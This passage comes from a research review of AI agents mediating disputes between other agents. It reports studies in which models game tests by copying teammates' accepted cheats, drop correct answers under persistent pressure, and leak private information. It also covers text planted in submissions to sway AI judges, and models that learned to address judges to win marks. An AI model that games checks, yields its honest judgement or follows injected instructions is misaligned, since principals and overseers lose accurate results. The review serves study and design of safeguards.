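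Tewolde and colleagues gave this choice to six language models, each told to maximise its own points. The models played four games in which individual and joint interests conflict. Before each game, they proposed rules for the device and voted on them. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone acts selfishly and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 without a device and 0.70 with one. With contracts, under which players agreed to give each other points for certain moves, they averaged 0.80.

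The benefit depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored above 0.85 with the device, but the much older GPT-4o scored only 0.24. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as the best choice but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". The researchers calculated that the average score would rise to 1 if users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

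This is good evidence that selfish agents will use a device that protects them from exploitation. But the players knew all the payoffs, so they had no hidden limits to lie about. They also didn't have to interpret a contract or agree on an amount.

### A market of self-interested agents

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tests a similar device in a simulated market. Eighteen agents, all based on DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. They could talk freely, and an agent could accept a trade, take the goods and deliver nothing. They were told that they had no loyalty to anyone and should maximise their own total.

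Agents could hand any trade to a neutral program. If both sides did so, neither could cheat. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added more and more agents that always cheated. The honest agents earned an average of 1,556 points with the program and 1,209 with conversation alone. They handed 58 per cent of their trades to the program.

Ng and Shen found a 29 per cent advantage over conversation alone, but they ran each version only once, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. In a later test, they replaced the simple cheats with agents instructed to sabotage the market, and the honest agents earned 14 per cent more. Ng and Shen think the clumsy saboteurs provided extra trading partners, but the increase could also be ordinary variation between runs. If so, chance alone can produce a difference about half as large as the advantage they found.

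The most effective saboteurs turned honest agents against each other and did not interfere with the program. They mentioned real trades and added claims about motives that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also made tempting offers and then cheated on them. The program could make a trade safe but couldn't persuade two suspicious agents to trade, so honest agents traded less with each other and their earnings fell by 13 per cent.

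Another version of the market had something like a court. A cheated agent could pay 1 point to file a complaint, and if it won, it received 3 points and the cheat paid 5. Honest agents earned 852 points in this version, less than with conversation alone. Ng and Shen say that the fee and the fines for invalid complaints discouraged agents from using it. An AI mediator that charges for each small dispute could discourage agents in the same way.

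Preventing cheating is easier in this market than in the refund dispute because every unit of a good is the same, so the program only has to make sure both sides deliver. A similar program could hold the buyer's $10,000 until the dataset arrives, but it couldn't decide whether labels with 12 per cent errors count as "cleaned". The agents would still need help settling that, and neither this experiment nor *CoopEval* tested such help.

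### Influencing which agents people choose

A dispute may be hard to settle because of the agents that the principals chose. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, May 2026) argues that mediation should start with that choice. The mediators in this paper limit which agents people can use, pay people to choose certain ones, recommend a combination of agents or control what information people have when they choose. They don't act for anyone, although Tennenholtz had earlier helped to develop the idea of delegating moves to a mediator.

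In one of the paper's examples, two companies bargain over a contract through agents. Company 1 chooses between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one. Company 2 has the same choice and can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Strong models and the tool both increase the total value of the deal, but the tool also shifts bargaining power towards company 2. The table shows what company 1 and company 2 get, in that order, after paying for their agents.

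| Company 2's choice | Company 1 chooses strong | Company 1 chooses cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Strong with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Company 1 does better with the cheap model whatever company 2 chooses. Company 2 always does best with the cheap model and the tool. They therefore get 3.90 each. Both would be slightly better off if they used strong models without the tool, but each would then gain by switching back.

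If the marketplace bans the tool, both companies choose cheap models and get 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises to 8.47, but company 2 loses 0.05, so it would have reason to oppose the ban. Company 1 gains 0.72 and could easily compensate company 2. Without that payment, the marketplace would be imposing the ban on company 2, which a mediator in the ordinary sense can't do.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also used results from real bargaining between 13 language models. If both sides could choose any model, one would pick Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Restricting both to a selection of Gemini models would raise their combined payoff by about 11 per cent. Recommending particular pairs of models and giving vouchers to users who follow the advice would raise it by about 30 per cent, and the vouchers would cost about a third of that gain.

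These figures are calculations from past results, and no users faced the restrictions or vouchers. The restriction works only if the marketplace also excludes one older Gemini model, because otherwise both sides might choose it and end up worse off than with no restriction. A marketplace would therefore need to know how every available model performs against every other, and to update its rules whenever a new model came out.

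The same approach could apply to instructions. If each company tells its agent to compete because it fears that the other will, both may end up with the 11 per cent success rate in AgentMediation. A marketplace could offer lower fees when both companies tell their agents to collaborate, but it would have to check the instructions, and a company could still give its agent a false limit.

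## Tests of language models: favouritism, leaks and manipulation

Two companies that tell their agents to collaborate still have to rely on the mediator. It could favour the party whose agent writes like the mediator, reveal what it heard in a caucus, follow instructions hidden in a party's submission, or give in to whichever side argues longest. Researchers have measured all four weaknesses in language models, but rarely in mediators. Most of the figures come from models that graded answers, assisted colleagues or argued with a user, so applying them to mediation is an inference.

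### Favouring familiar text

Developers often use one language model to judge others by showing it two answers to the same question and asking which is better. A mediator that reads the buyer's and the seller's accounts of the same dataset has a similar task, although it doesn't have to name a winner.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge pairs of one another's answers to 194 prompts. A family is a line of related models from one developer. The two answers in each pair came from different families. Every judge saw each pair in both orders, and no judge assessed its own answers.

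The Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers 62 per cent of the time, but the other judges preferred them 54 per cent of the time, so only the difference of about 8 points suggests favouritism. The Yi judge also seems to have favoured its own family, even though it chose Yi's answers only about half of the time, because the other judges chose them 42 per cent of the time. By this measure, all four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, with an average of 6.7. If a mediator's opinion of the merits shifted by that average, sharing a model family with the seller's agent would turn about 67 in every thousand disputes in the seller's favour.

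Familiarity may explain much of this. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per word, and the family effect shrank by 61 per cent when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for predictability. A mediator might therefore rate the seller's account as clearer only because the seller's agent words things as the mediator would.

Other tests, also mostly of older models, give mixed results. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own output, while two weaker Claude models hardly did and the small Llama 3 8B underrated its own. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges favoured their own family by 3.8 and 2.6 points, and a third was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *UDA* (2025) found self-preference ranging from minus 38 to plus 90 per cent on one benchmark. An operator would have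 to test the model it uses and retest after each update.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to reducing this bias, and explores changing the style of the answers and the data used in a model's later training. If familiarity is the main cause, rewriting both parties' submissions in one style before the mediator reads them might help, though the rewriting could lose a party's best point.

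The order of the answers mattered more than the family. Awuni and colleagues' judges chose the first answer 78 per cent of the time, and they reversed their verdict in 55 per cent of pairs when the answers swapped places. A judge choosing at random would reverse its verdict in 50 per cent. A mediator with this bias would favour whichever side it read first.

The usual remedy is to run the comparison in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie. That removes the advantage of going first, but with these judges it would have turned more than half of the pairs into ties. Earlier research also found that judges tend to prefer longer answers, and an agent can easily lengthen its submission.

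### Errors that all the models share

If a mediator comes from the same model family as both agents, there is no reason to expect it to favour either one's style, but all three models may make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when from different companies. When one model graded the others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake.

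In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 91 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98 per cent of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which model was right.

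Suppose both agents and the mediator in the refund dispute assume that "cleaned" means an error rate below 5 per cent, although people in the trade use the word for any dataset that somebody has checked once. The seller's agent would concede a point its principal could have won. Nobody would object, and the quick settlement would look like a success.

Models from different providers tend to make similar errors, which weakens the case for combining their recommendations into one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The study of Colombian law recommends using a better single model or giving it reliable sources. For the dataset, one such source could be the marketplace's own definition of "cleaned".

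### Secrets in the mediator's messages

A mediator that holds caucuses has to use what each side tells it without revealing it to the other side. The closest tests of this come from offices where one AI system serves several people.

Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, wrote 265 workplace tasks in which everyone cooperates. In the version most like mediation, one model has everybody's information. It lists the facts that matter for a decision, then decides from that list. It should leave out private details that the decision doesn't require. A list for scheduling a meeting, for example, should include that someone is busy at ten, but not that they are seeing a doctor.

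Even with strict privacy instructions, the models listed between 19 per cent (GPT-6 Astra) and 50 per cent (Kimi-K2.5) of the items they should have left out. Claude Fable 5.1 listed 40 per cent. These figures overstate the risk of a leak in any one conversation, because Gupta and colleagues counted an item if it appeared in any of three runs, and the list went to the next stage of the same system. But a model that picks the wrong facts to use will probably also pick the wrong ones to repeat.

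The models were more likely to disclose private details that had some apparent connection to the task. GPT-5.6 Sol listed only 0.2 per cent of the personal details that were unrelated to the task, but 36 per cent of the private details attached to useful facts and 43 per cent of the items that only seemed relevant to the decision. A reservation point is highly relevant to a settlement, so it may be among the secrets a model is most likely to reveal.

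*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model reveals when it speaks for one employee in a team chat and knows things the employee said in private. Without privacy instructions, GPT-5.5 revealed private information in 49 per cent of 562 chats, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39 per cent. The strictest instructions cut both to about 9 per cent, but the share of useful answers fell from 82 to 66 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from 75 to 66 per cent for Gemini.

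Models leaked secrets more often in group chats than in private conversations. In a separate comparison, Ruzzetti and colleagues told the models who should not learn the secret, but GPT-5.5 still revealed it in 27 per cent of group chats, compared with 14 per cent of chats where only one person would read the reply. This suggests that a mediator is more likely to leak in a joint session than in a caucus. Some of the leaks by the strongest models occurred in chats where the same model, asked separately, had correctly identified who should know what, so a mediator may break confidentiality even when it can work out what to keep secret.

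Other remedies also withhold useful information. When Gupta and colleagues filtered GPT-5.6 Sol's output, the share of private items disclosed fell from 25 to 6 per cent, but the share of necessary facts disclosed also fell, from 97 per cent to between 75 and 78 per cent. In mediation, a filter that cautious might also remove the hint that the buyer would value corrected labels. Giving each person a separate agent roughly halved the average share of private items disclosed, largely because the agents shared less of everything.

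*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on tasks with several users. In one task, the model guarded confidential records, and some users falsely claimed to have permission to see them. Violations became more common as the conversations went on.

Leaks often come as helpful explanations. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which trained agents to protect their principals' interests, describes failures in which an agent made a legitimate request and then added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. A mediator could do the same by asking the seller to raise its offer "because the buyer can't afford to go to court". Hints may be more common than plain statements. In the simulated negotiations of *MAGPIE* (2025), GPT-4 fully disclosed 11 per cent of private items and partly disclosed another 49 per cent when not explicitly told to keep them secret.

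### Secrets in the proposed terms

A mediator can also reveal one side's limit without stating it. Suppose both sides in the refund dispute know that the mediator recommends the midpoint between their limits. The seller, who would pay up to $6,000, hears a recommendation of $5,000 and works out that the buyer would accept $4,000. It can then reject the recommendation, return to direct talks and offer $4,000.

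The mediator could hide the limit by shifting its figure at random by up to $500 either way. A seller who saw a recommendation of $5,000 would then know only that the buyer's limit is between $3,000 and $5,000. But if the two limits were less than $1,000 apart, the shift could push the recommendation outside them, and one side would refuse it even though a deal was possible.

Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, tested a similar remedy on negotiators' offers. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, prediction programs estimated the negotiator's limit from the offers and their timing. Their estimates were off by no more than 5 per cent of the possible range about 82 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent of the time for simply guessing the average. When Rani added random changes to the offers, the programs' success rate fell to between 33 and 40 per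 cent, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97 to 90 per cent.

This test used formula-based negotiators rather than language models. Their formula set the last possible offer equal to the negotiator's limit, which caused much of the leak. A language model that bargains less predictably may reveal less, and a mediator makes far fewer proposals than a negotiator makes offers.

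The evidence from mediation is indirect. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, 70 of the 75 proposals that the AI based on its confidential interviews included terms on closing dates or payment. A seller can infer from a clause requiring a quick sale that the buyer is in a hurry. Such clues did little harm because the parties had already agreed on the price. If a mediator proposed the same clause while the price was still open, the seller could hold out for more.

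### Text aimed at the mediator

A language model receives both its instructions and the parties' evidence as text, and it can confuse the two. A party could exploit this by adding instructions for the mediator to its submission.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested whether models that judge pairs of answers could be manipulated by text in the answers. In 300 pairs, the wrong answer included added text addressed to the judge. Most of the larger judges resisted, and many became more accurate. One kind of added text raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Haiku from 75 to 88 per cent. The small model Qwen3.5-4B was much easier to mislead, and the same text misled it in 77 per cent of cases.

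The rise in accuracy is only limited reassurance, because the researchers always added the text to the wrong answer. A judge could score higher simply by treating such text as a sign that the answer was wrong. In a real dispute, the party with the better case might also try to influence the mediator, or might submit a document from the other side that contained such text. A mediator that counted the text against that party would misjudge the merits.

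The weakness of small models matters because operators can't spend much on computing for a small dispute. An operator that mediates $100 refunds will be tempted to use a cheap model, which may be the easiest kind to mislead.

Agents may also learn this behaviour without anyone asking for it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained to get high marks from an AI judge. They began adding text aimed at the judge and redefining the task so that their own answer fitted it and a rival's didn't. The same could happen if a company trained its agent on disputes before an AI mediator and rewarded it for better terms. None of these experiments involved mediation, where the other party can also tell the mediator that something is wrong.

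### Giving in to the party that insists

A party might also sway a mediator without hidden text, by arguing until it gives in. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, measured how long four commercial models held to a correct position. Another model played a user who was certain of something untrue, such as that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road. This user never gave way and had to make a new argument each time. The table shows how often each model ended up stating the user's view as generally true, in 100 conversations about false beliefs and 100 about stereotypes.

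| Model | False beliefs, within 5 replies | False beliefs, within 25 replies | Stereotypes, within 5 replies | Stereotypes, within 25 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false beliefs include the 2 to 8 per cent of cases in which the model didn't give the right answer at the start. In the rest, the model gave the right answer first and then abandoned it.

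The models often abandoned correct answers without being convinced they were wrong. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct answer in 50 to 89 per cent of the replies that abandoned it. Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position in 44 per cent of the turns that used them.

A purchasing agent can send 25 messages in a minute and never gets tired. If the seller's agent keeps insisting that "cleaned" only means somebody looked at the labels, the mediator may eventually agree. A limit on messages should help, but two of the four models had already accepted about half of the false beliefs within five replies. In a joint session, the buyer's agent would push back, which might stop the mediator from giving in or might only reward the more stubborn side. A caucus is closer to Tang and colleagues' test because the mediator hears from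 one party at a time.

This may be partly because developers mostly train chat models on conversations with a single user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues point out that such training gives a model no rule for resolving conflicts between users, and warn that the model may favour assertive wording or the account that dominates the conversation. In their tests, models often applied priorities inconsistently even though the tasks specified whose instructions took precedence, a ranking that does not exist between a buyer and a seller.

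*DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, found that models deferred to clients in a less obvious way, by adopting a client's unverified version of events and then using sound legal knowledge to support it. In a caucus, the seller's agent could describe in detail quality checks that never took place, and the mediator could build a careful argument on them.

One possible remedy is to have a second copy of the mediator, which hasn't spoken to either party, compare their arguments before the mediator recommends anything. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models gave in to a user's objection more readily during a conversation than when they compared the two positions as an outside judge. A casual, assertive objection sometimes persuaded them more than detailed reasoning did. The second copy would have to read the arguments in both orders, because order so easily swayed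 Awuni and colleagues' judges.

Yang and Nyarko mention research in which people exploited AI negotiators through persistence, but argue that this matters less for a neutral third party that never bargains. Their argument is reasonable for their own system, which stepped in only after the parties had reached a deal. A mediator that recommends an amount while both sides are still arguing is more exposed to such pressure.

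Two mediation experiments provide some direct evidence of deference. The first version of Bergen and Kraus's AI agreed with students too readily, and some mediators in *ProMediConv* accepted superficial agreements. Neither experiment measured what happens when one party is much more insistent than the other.

### A dishonest claim that stands

A mediator that accepts a false claim may encourage other agents to make the same claim. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In teams of agents based on one OpenAI model, 4 per cent cheated after seeing only honest work, but 94 per cent did after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer turned down all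 but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that saw them cheated too. When an honest agent gave a warning before a cheat had been accepted, 20 per cent still cheated, compared with 82 per cent when the warning came afterwards. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

These were coding tasks that no honest agent could pass, so the rates may be much lower in disputes that a party can win honestly. But Vaid's results suggest that if a seller's agent pays a smaller refund by claiming checks it never made, some of the other sellers' agents that can read the settlement will make the same claim. Correcting the record later would only partly help, since a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. The mediator would do better to ask for proof before the parties settle.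 In the jersey dispute, the AI mediator built by Hale and Gratch asked the parties to back up their claims more often than the human novices did. However, a dishonest agent can answer with another false claim.

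## What an AI mediator between agents would need, and what services offer now

Some of what human mediators do could also work between AI agents, while other methods depend on feelings that agents may not have.

### Which human methods have a counterpart

In the table, "supported" means that theory and experiments with AI mediators both give some reason to expect a method to work between agents. "Untested" means that the method has a clear counterpart for agents, but nobody seems to have tried it on agents with opposing principals. "Doubtful" means that whatever makes the method work on people is probably missing between agents, or that the method could harm the principals.

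| What the mediator does | Counterpart between agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Finds trade-offs | Comparing what each term is worth to each principal | Supported |
| Elicits options | Asking agents, or their principals, what else would solve the problem | Untested |
| Interviews each side privately | A separate channel to each agent | Untested |
| Helps a party save face | Hiding a concession until the other side has made one too | Untested |
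| Builds trust | Letting principals inspect the mediator's rules | Doubtful |
| Calms anger | None, unless an agent imitates anger | Doubtful |
| Presses a party to accept | Repeated urging | Doubtful |

The case for using an AI mediator between agents is strongest for finding trade-offs, because this doesn't depend on feelings and the AI mediator in the jersey dispute did it far more often than human novices. However, that mediator could see both sides' priorities, and one of the parties was a person.

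Eliciting interests may be harder with agents than with people. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators in the United States and the United Arab Emirates for *MedAIting with the Mediators*, and 17 of them used open-ended questions. One mediator told a textbook story about two people who want the same orange. A mediator who asks why learns that one wants the pulp and the other the rind, so both can have everything they want. An agent told to get the orange may not know why its principal wants it. The mediator would then have to ask the principal, which is slower and takes up somebody's time.

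Thirteen of the mediators used caucuses, partly to ask questions that are hard to raise in front of the other side, such as "Could you actually pay this?" One mediator explained that a caucus spares people from admitting something to someone they don't trust. An agent needs the same privacy, because an admission can cost its principal money.

Companies also have commercial reasons to save face. If other buyers learn that the seller paid $5,000 for one faulty dataset, they may ask for the same. John Dunlop's technique, in which the mediator announces a deal only if both sides have privately said yes, would protect a company from appearing ready to concede, whether or not anyone's pride is involved.

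Rapport is a poor model for trust between agents. One of the interviewed mediators said that she sometimes breaks rules "if it feels right", and that it works out beautifully. Companies that let software settle their disputes will probably prefer a mediator that follows rules they have read. Calming anger matters only if an agent behaves angrily, as the AI buyer in the jersey dispute did because it was instructed to. Pressing agents to settle might raise the settlement rate because language models tend to give in to persistence, but the agents' principals would bear the loss.

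Sixteen of the 21 mediators were interested in an AI that would assist in a session without taking it over, for instance by listing issues or suggesting a way out of an impasse. One said that "AI is still not very good at reading subtle nonverbal cues". That is a serious shortcoming with a divorcing couple, but it hardly matters when both parties communicate in text.

Another mediator's example applies better to agents. Someone demands that the office temperature be turned down, but is upset about an uncle's death from pneumonia three years earlier. A company's demand can also have a cause that isn't in the dispute file, such as a product launch on Friday. Garcia Ayala and colleagues asked about mediation between people in a room, so the interviews can't show how mediators would handle agents. But the interviews do suggest that the real reason for a dispute often comes out only when a mediator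 departs from the plan.

### Authority to settle, and a limit on it

When a principal authorizes its agent to settle, the instructions have to allow for trades between money and other terms. If the buyer tells its agent to accept only refunds of $4,000 or more, the agent must refuse a refund of $3,250 plus corrected labels, even though that package is worth $6,250 to the buyer. If the buyer also tells the agent to count corrected labels as worth $3,000, the agent can accept any refund of $1,000 or more that comes with them. Correcting the labels costs the seller $500, so the seller's agent could pay up to $5,500 with corrected labels, or $6,000 without them.

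Before mediation starts, the mediator must know that each agent has this authority, but it doesn't have to know the limit. Each principal could sign a statement that its agent may settle claims about this order until a certain date, within a confidential limit. A separate program could store the limit and return yes or no when the mediator submits terms to check against it.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal the limit if the mediator may ask enough questions. If it starts with a range of $10,000 and tests the middle each time, ten questions narrow the range to about $10, while three narrow it only to $1,250. The program should therefore answer only a few questions per dispute.

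People disagree about how far the law already deals with agents. Anthropic's researchers wrote that legal frameworks for such transactions don't exist yet. But the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitrations and mediations, points out in *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* that a US model statute, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, already provides for contracts that electronic agents form with each other, even if no person reviewed the terms. UNCITRAL extended the same principle to cross-border trade in a 2024 model law on automated contracting.

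Both views can be right, because the statutes help to establish that two programs can form a contract but leave open what happens when an agent settles for less than its principal allowed. The summary of *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast with the association's president, Bridget McCormack, lists authority and ratification (a principal's later approval of an unauthorised deal) among the new questions for lawyers. Until courts answer them, a principal is safest setting a limit it would be willing to be held to.

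### Who built the mediator, who pays it and what it earns

Before agreeing to mediation, both principals should know who operates the mediator, who pays for it, which company built its model, and whether that company also built either agent. A mediator from the same model family as one side's agent may favour that side's wording.

A product called "mediation" may belong to one of the parties. Proto's *Introducing Mediation* (2026) announces a mode in its customer-service software that reviews a disagreement, for example between a customer and a bank, and proposes a resolution. The software runs in the inbox where staff answer complaints, so the bank presumably pays for it. The proposed terms might be fair, but a customer would want to know who pays for the software before treating them as neutral.

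Garcia Ayala and colleagues describe a related difficulty that disclosure can't remove. An AI that assists a mediation has to rank the wishes of the mediators, the parties, the institution that hosts the process and the client who pays, and any ranking will disappoint somebody. In a dispute between agents, it also has to rank the wishes of the marketplace and the model's developer. An operator could at least publish the ranking. If the marketplace wants disputes closed within an hour and the buyer wants the labels checked first, the buyer should know in advance whose wish takes priority.

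Consent to AI mediation means little if a party has no other way to settle the dispute. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes an AI-assisted arbitration service that both parties must opt into; otherwise, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. A marketplace that names an AI mediator in its terms of service could offer a similar choice. The principal should make that choice, since an agent might accept any condition required to complete a purchase.

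The mediator's pay should be the same whether or not the parties settle. But a developer paid a flat fee could still train the model towards settlements, so customers also need a way to test it. They could plant artificial disputes among the real ones, using agents whose limits they have set themselves. Suppose that a deal is possible in 750 of 1,000 such disputes. A mediator that settles 700 may be doing well. If it settles 800, then in at least 50 disputes one or both parties have accepted something worse than walking away. The same test can measure joint gains.

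### Keeping secrets from more than the other party

A confidential channel has to keep what the buyer's agent says from the seller's agent. Models leak confidential information, so the safest design gives each side a separate session and lets only a fixed program combine the two sets of limits. The model that writes to the seller then doesn't have the buyer's limits, so it can't reveal them.

An operator that mediates thousands of refunds will know what each regular seller is willing to pay, and could sell that knowledge or train its next model on it. If the operator also supplies negotiating agents, it could use the knowledge to give them an advantage in the next deal. The confidentiality terms should therefore cover both the operator and the model's developer, and set a date for deleting the parties' limits.

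Mediation may also be followed by arbitration, and under UNCITRAL's Model Law the same person can't do both unless the parties agree. It isn't obvious how that rule applies to software. A fresh copy of the mediator's model has no record of the caucuses, so it may be a safer arbitrator than a human mediator who tries to forget them. But that copy must not have access to the mediation file, because the file would show it what the parties told the mediator in confidence.

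Each principal needs to see how its agent settled, but confidentiality makes that record harder to design. The buyer could receive its agent's private exchanges with the mediator, everything the mediator sent to both sides, and the final terms with reasons. An outside auditor could read both sides' exchanges and check whether the mediator told each side the truth about the other. The record should be short enough for a person to read, because a company will not read 40 pages for every $100 refund.

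### Facts that neither agent controls

An agent can claim to have run quality checks that never happened, so a mediator needs sources that the parties didn't write for the dispute. The most relevant new standard is the Legal Context Protocol, which the American Arbitration Association launched with the software company Integra Ledger on 24 June 2026. The press release, *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (Cejvan, 2026), lists Google, IBM and Wayfair among the founding contributors.

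The protocol preserves the terms of a sale. A seller publishes a file that links to its terms at a standard address on its website. Before paying, the buyer's agent downloads the terms and computes their fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The fingerprint goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree about which terms applied, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its copy and compare it with the one in the record.

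The Legal Context Protocol's *In Practice*, drafted before the launch, describes an invented case. A hospital's agent orders a scanner for $185,000, and seven weeks later the manufacturer delivers a model worth $95,000. The manufacturer's order system shows only "MRI Scanner", but the manufacturer had signed a checkout record with the model number. The offers and prices in the negotiation also had digital fingerprints. An arbitrator orders the manufacturer to deliver the right scanner or refund the money and pay damages.

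That dispute is easy to settle once the records exist, because a model number means the same thing to everyone. In the dataset dispute, the same kind of records would prove that the dataset was listed as "cleaned", which the seller never denied. The parties would still disagree about what "cleaned" means. The American Arbitration Association says the protocol makes an agreement provable but not enforceable.

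*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a proposed technical standard for disputes between agents, rejects the assumption that a valid cryptographic proof of a transaction shows that the seller kept its promise. Under a September version, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), software would automatically resolve disputes over the cryptographic records, while disputes over meaning would go to arbitration. The IETF, which develops internet standards, publishes such drafts from anyone who submits them, so publication doesn't mean approval.

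The protocol also does little to settle whether an agent had authority to act. The American Arbitration Association's *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes* describes the protocol as a standard place to find the terms, the governing law and the agent's authority. But the summary of McCormack's podcast states that the protocol doesn't solve problems of agent authority or mistakes by models. A file can record that an agent claimed permission to sell a dataset without proving that the principal gave that permission.

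Adopting the protocol also does not commit anyone to mediation. *The Standard*, another part of the Legal Context Protocol draft, requires only a link to the terms and makes a dispute process optional. The draft lists mediation among the processes that a seller can name. An even earlier draft, Agent Legal Context's *Dispute Resolution*, takes disputes through filing, evidence, review, hearing, ruling and enforcement, and the only way to end one before a ruling is to withdraw.

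The association sells dispute resolution, so its role in a standard that can direct disputes to a provider deserves some scrutiny. It calls itself a steward of the protocol but says it has no seat on the governing technical committee. Sellers can name any provider.

### A way out to a human or an arbitrator

Some disputes need a ruling. If the seller has 300 other listings that promise "cleaned" labels, it may prefer a ruling on what the word means to a settlement with one buyer. Other disputes need a human, for example when the mediator finds signs of fraud or neither agent can say what its principal wants.

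The association first offered its AI Arbitrator for construction disputes and has since extended it to other commercial ones. The parties submit documents and correct the AI's summaries of them. The AI then analyses the issues and drafts an award, but a human arbitrator makes the decision, and reviews, edits and issues the award. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed.

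The American Arbitration Association advertises that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by at least 35 per cent and finishes cases 20 to 25 per cent faster, and it attributes these figures to early results. But its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025) gave the same figures in October 2025, before the system launched, and attributed them to early testing. According to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the system had not yet produced an award as of March 2026. The figures therefore seem to come from tests, and they don't cover whether the losing side accepted the result or a court upheld it.

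An award can be annulled when the human arbitrator contributes too little, as happened in a Canadian case. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* reports that an association of care providers claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority. An arbitrator dismissed the claim because a 90-day deadline in the contract had passed. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

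*AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision* (Sookman, 2026) reproduces much of the judgment in translation. The arbitrator had relied on a scholarly article and several court decisions, none of which existed. The court had no expert evidence that the arbitrator used AI, but inferred it from the invented sources. It held that parties who choose an arbitrator can expect that person to decide the case, and that this arbitrator had handed the decision to AI and failed to check the result. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

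The court didn't forbid arbitrators to use AI. It accepted that an award might stand if the arbitrator had used AI very little or only on a minor point. Wolters Kluwer adds that the Quebec rule closely resembles provisions in the New York Convention, the treaty under which most countries enforce foreign awards, so courts elsewhere may find the reasoning useful.

The invented sources also made the arbitrator's overreliance on AI unusually easy to detect. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect such overreliance when there are no obvious mistakes. If the model had cited real decisions, the arbitrator could have signed the award unread, and the claimants would probably never have known. As models make fewer of these errors, parties will depend more on logs that show what the human read and changed.

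Mediation avoids the legal problem, because a mediator has no decision to delegate, but it may be worse at exposing invented cases. Suppose an AI mediator invents cases and tells the seller's agent in a caucus that they read "cleaned" as a promise of at most 5 per cent errors. The seller pays more, the exchange stays confidential, and no judge looks up the citations. An AI mediator that mentions a legal source should have to supply a copy that both principals can open.

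Other services leave the human out. Abba Baba (2026) describes a marketplace where software holds agents' payments in escrow until the deal is complete. If a buyer complains, an AI evaluates the evidence and the software pays out accordingly, which makes this arbitration rather than mediation. Abba Baba advertises rulings in 30 seconds with no filing fee. The company listed its contracts on a network for testing software, so at that point the rulings may not have moved any real money.

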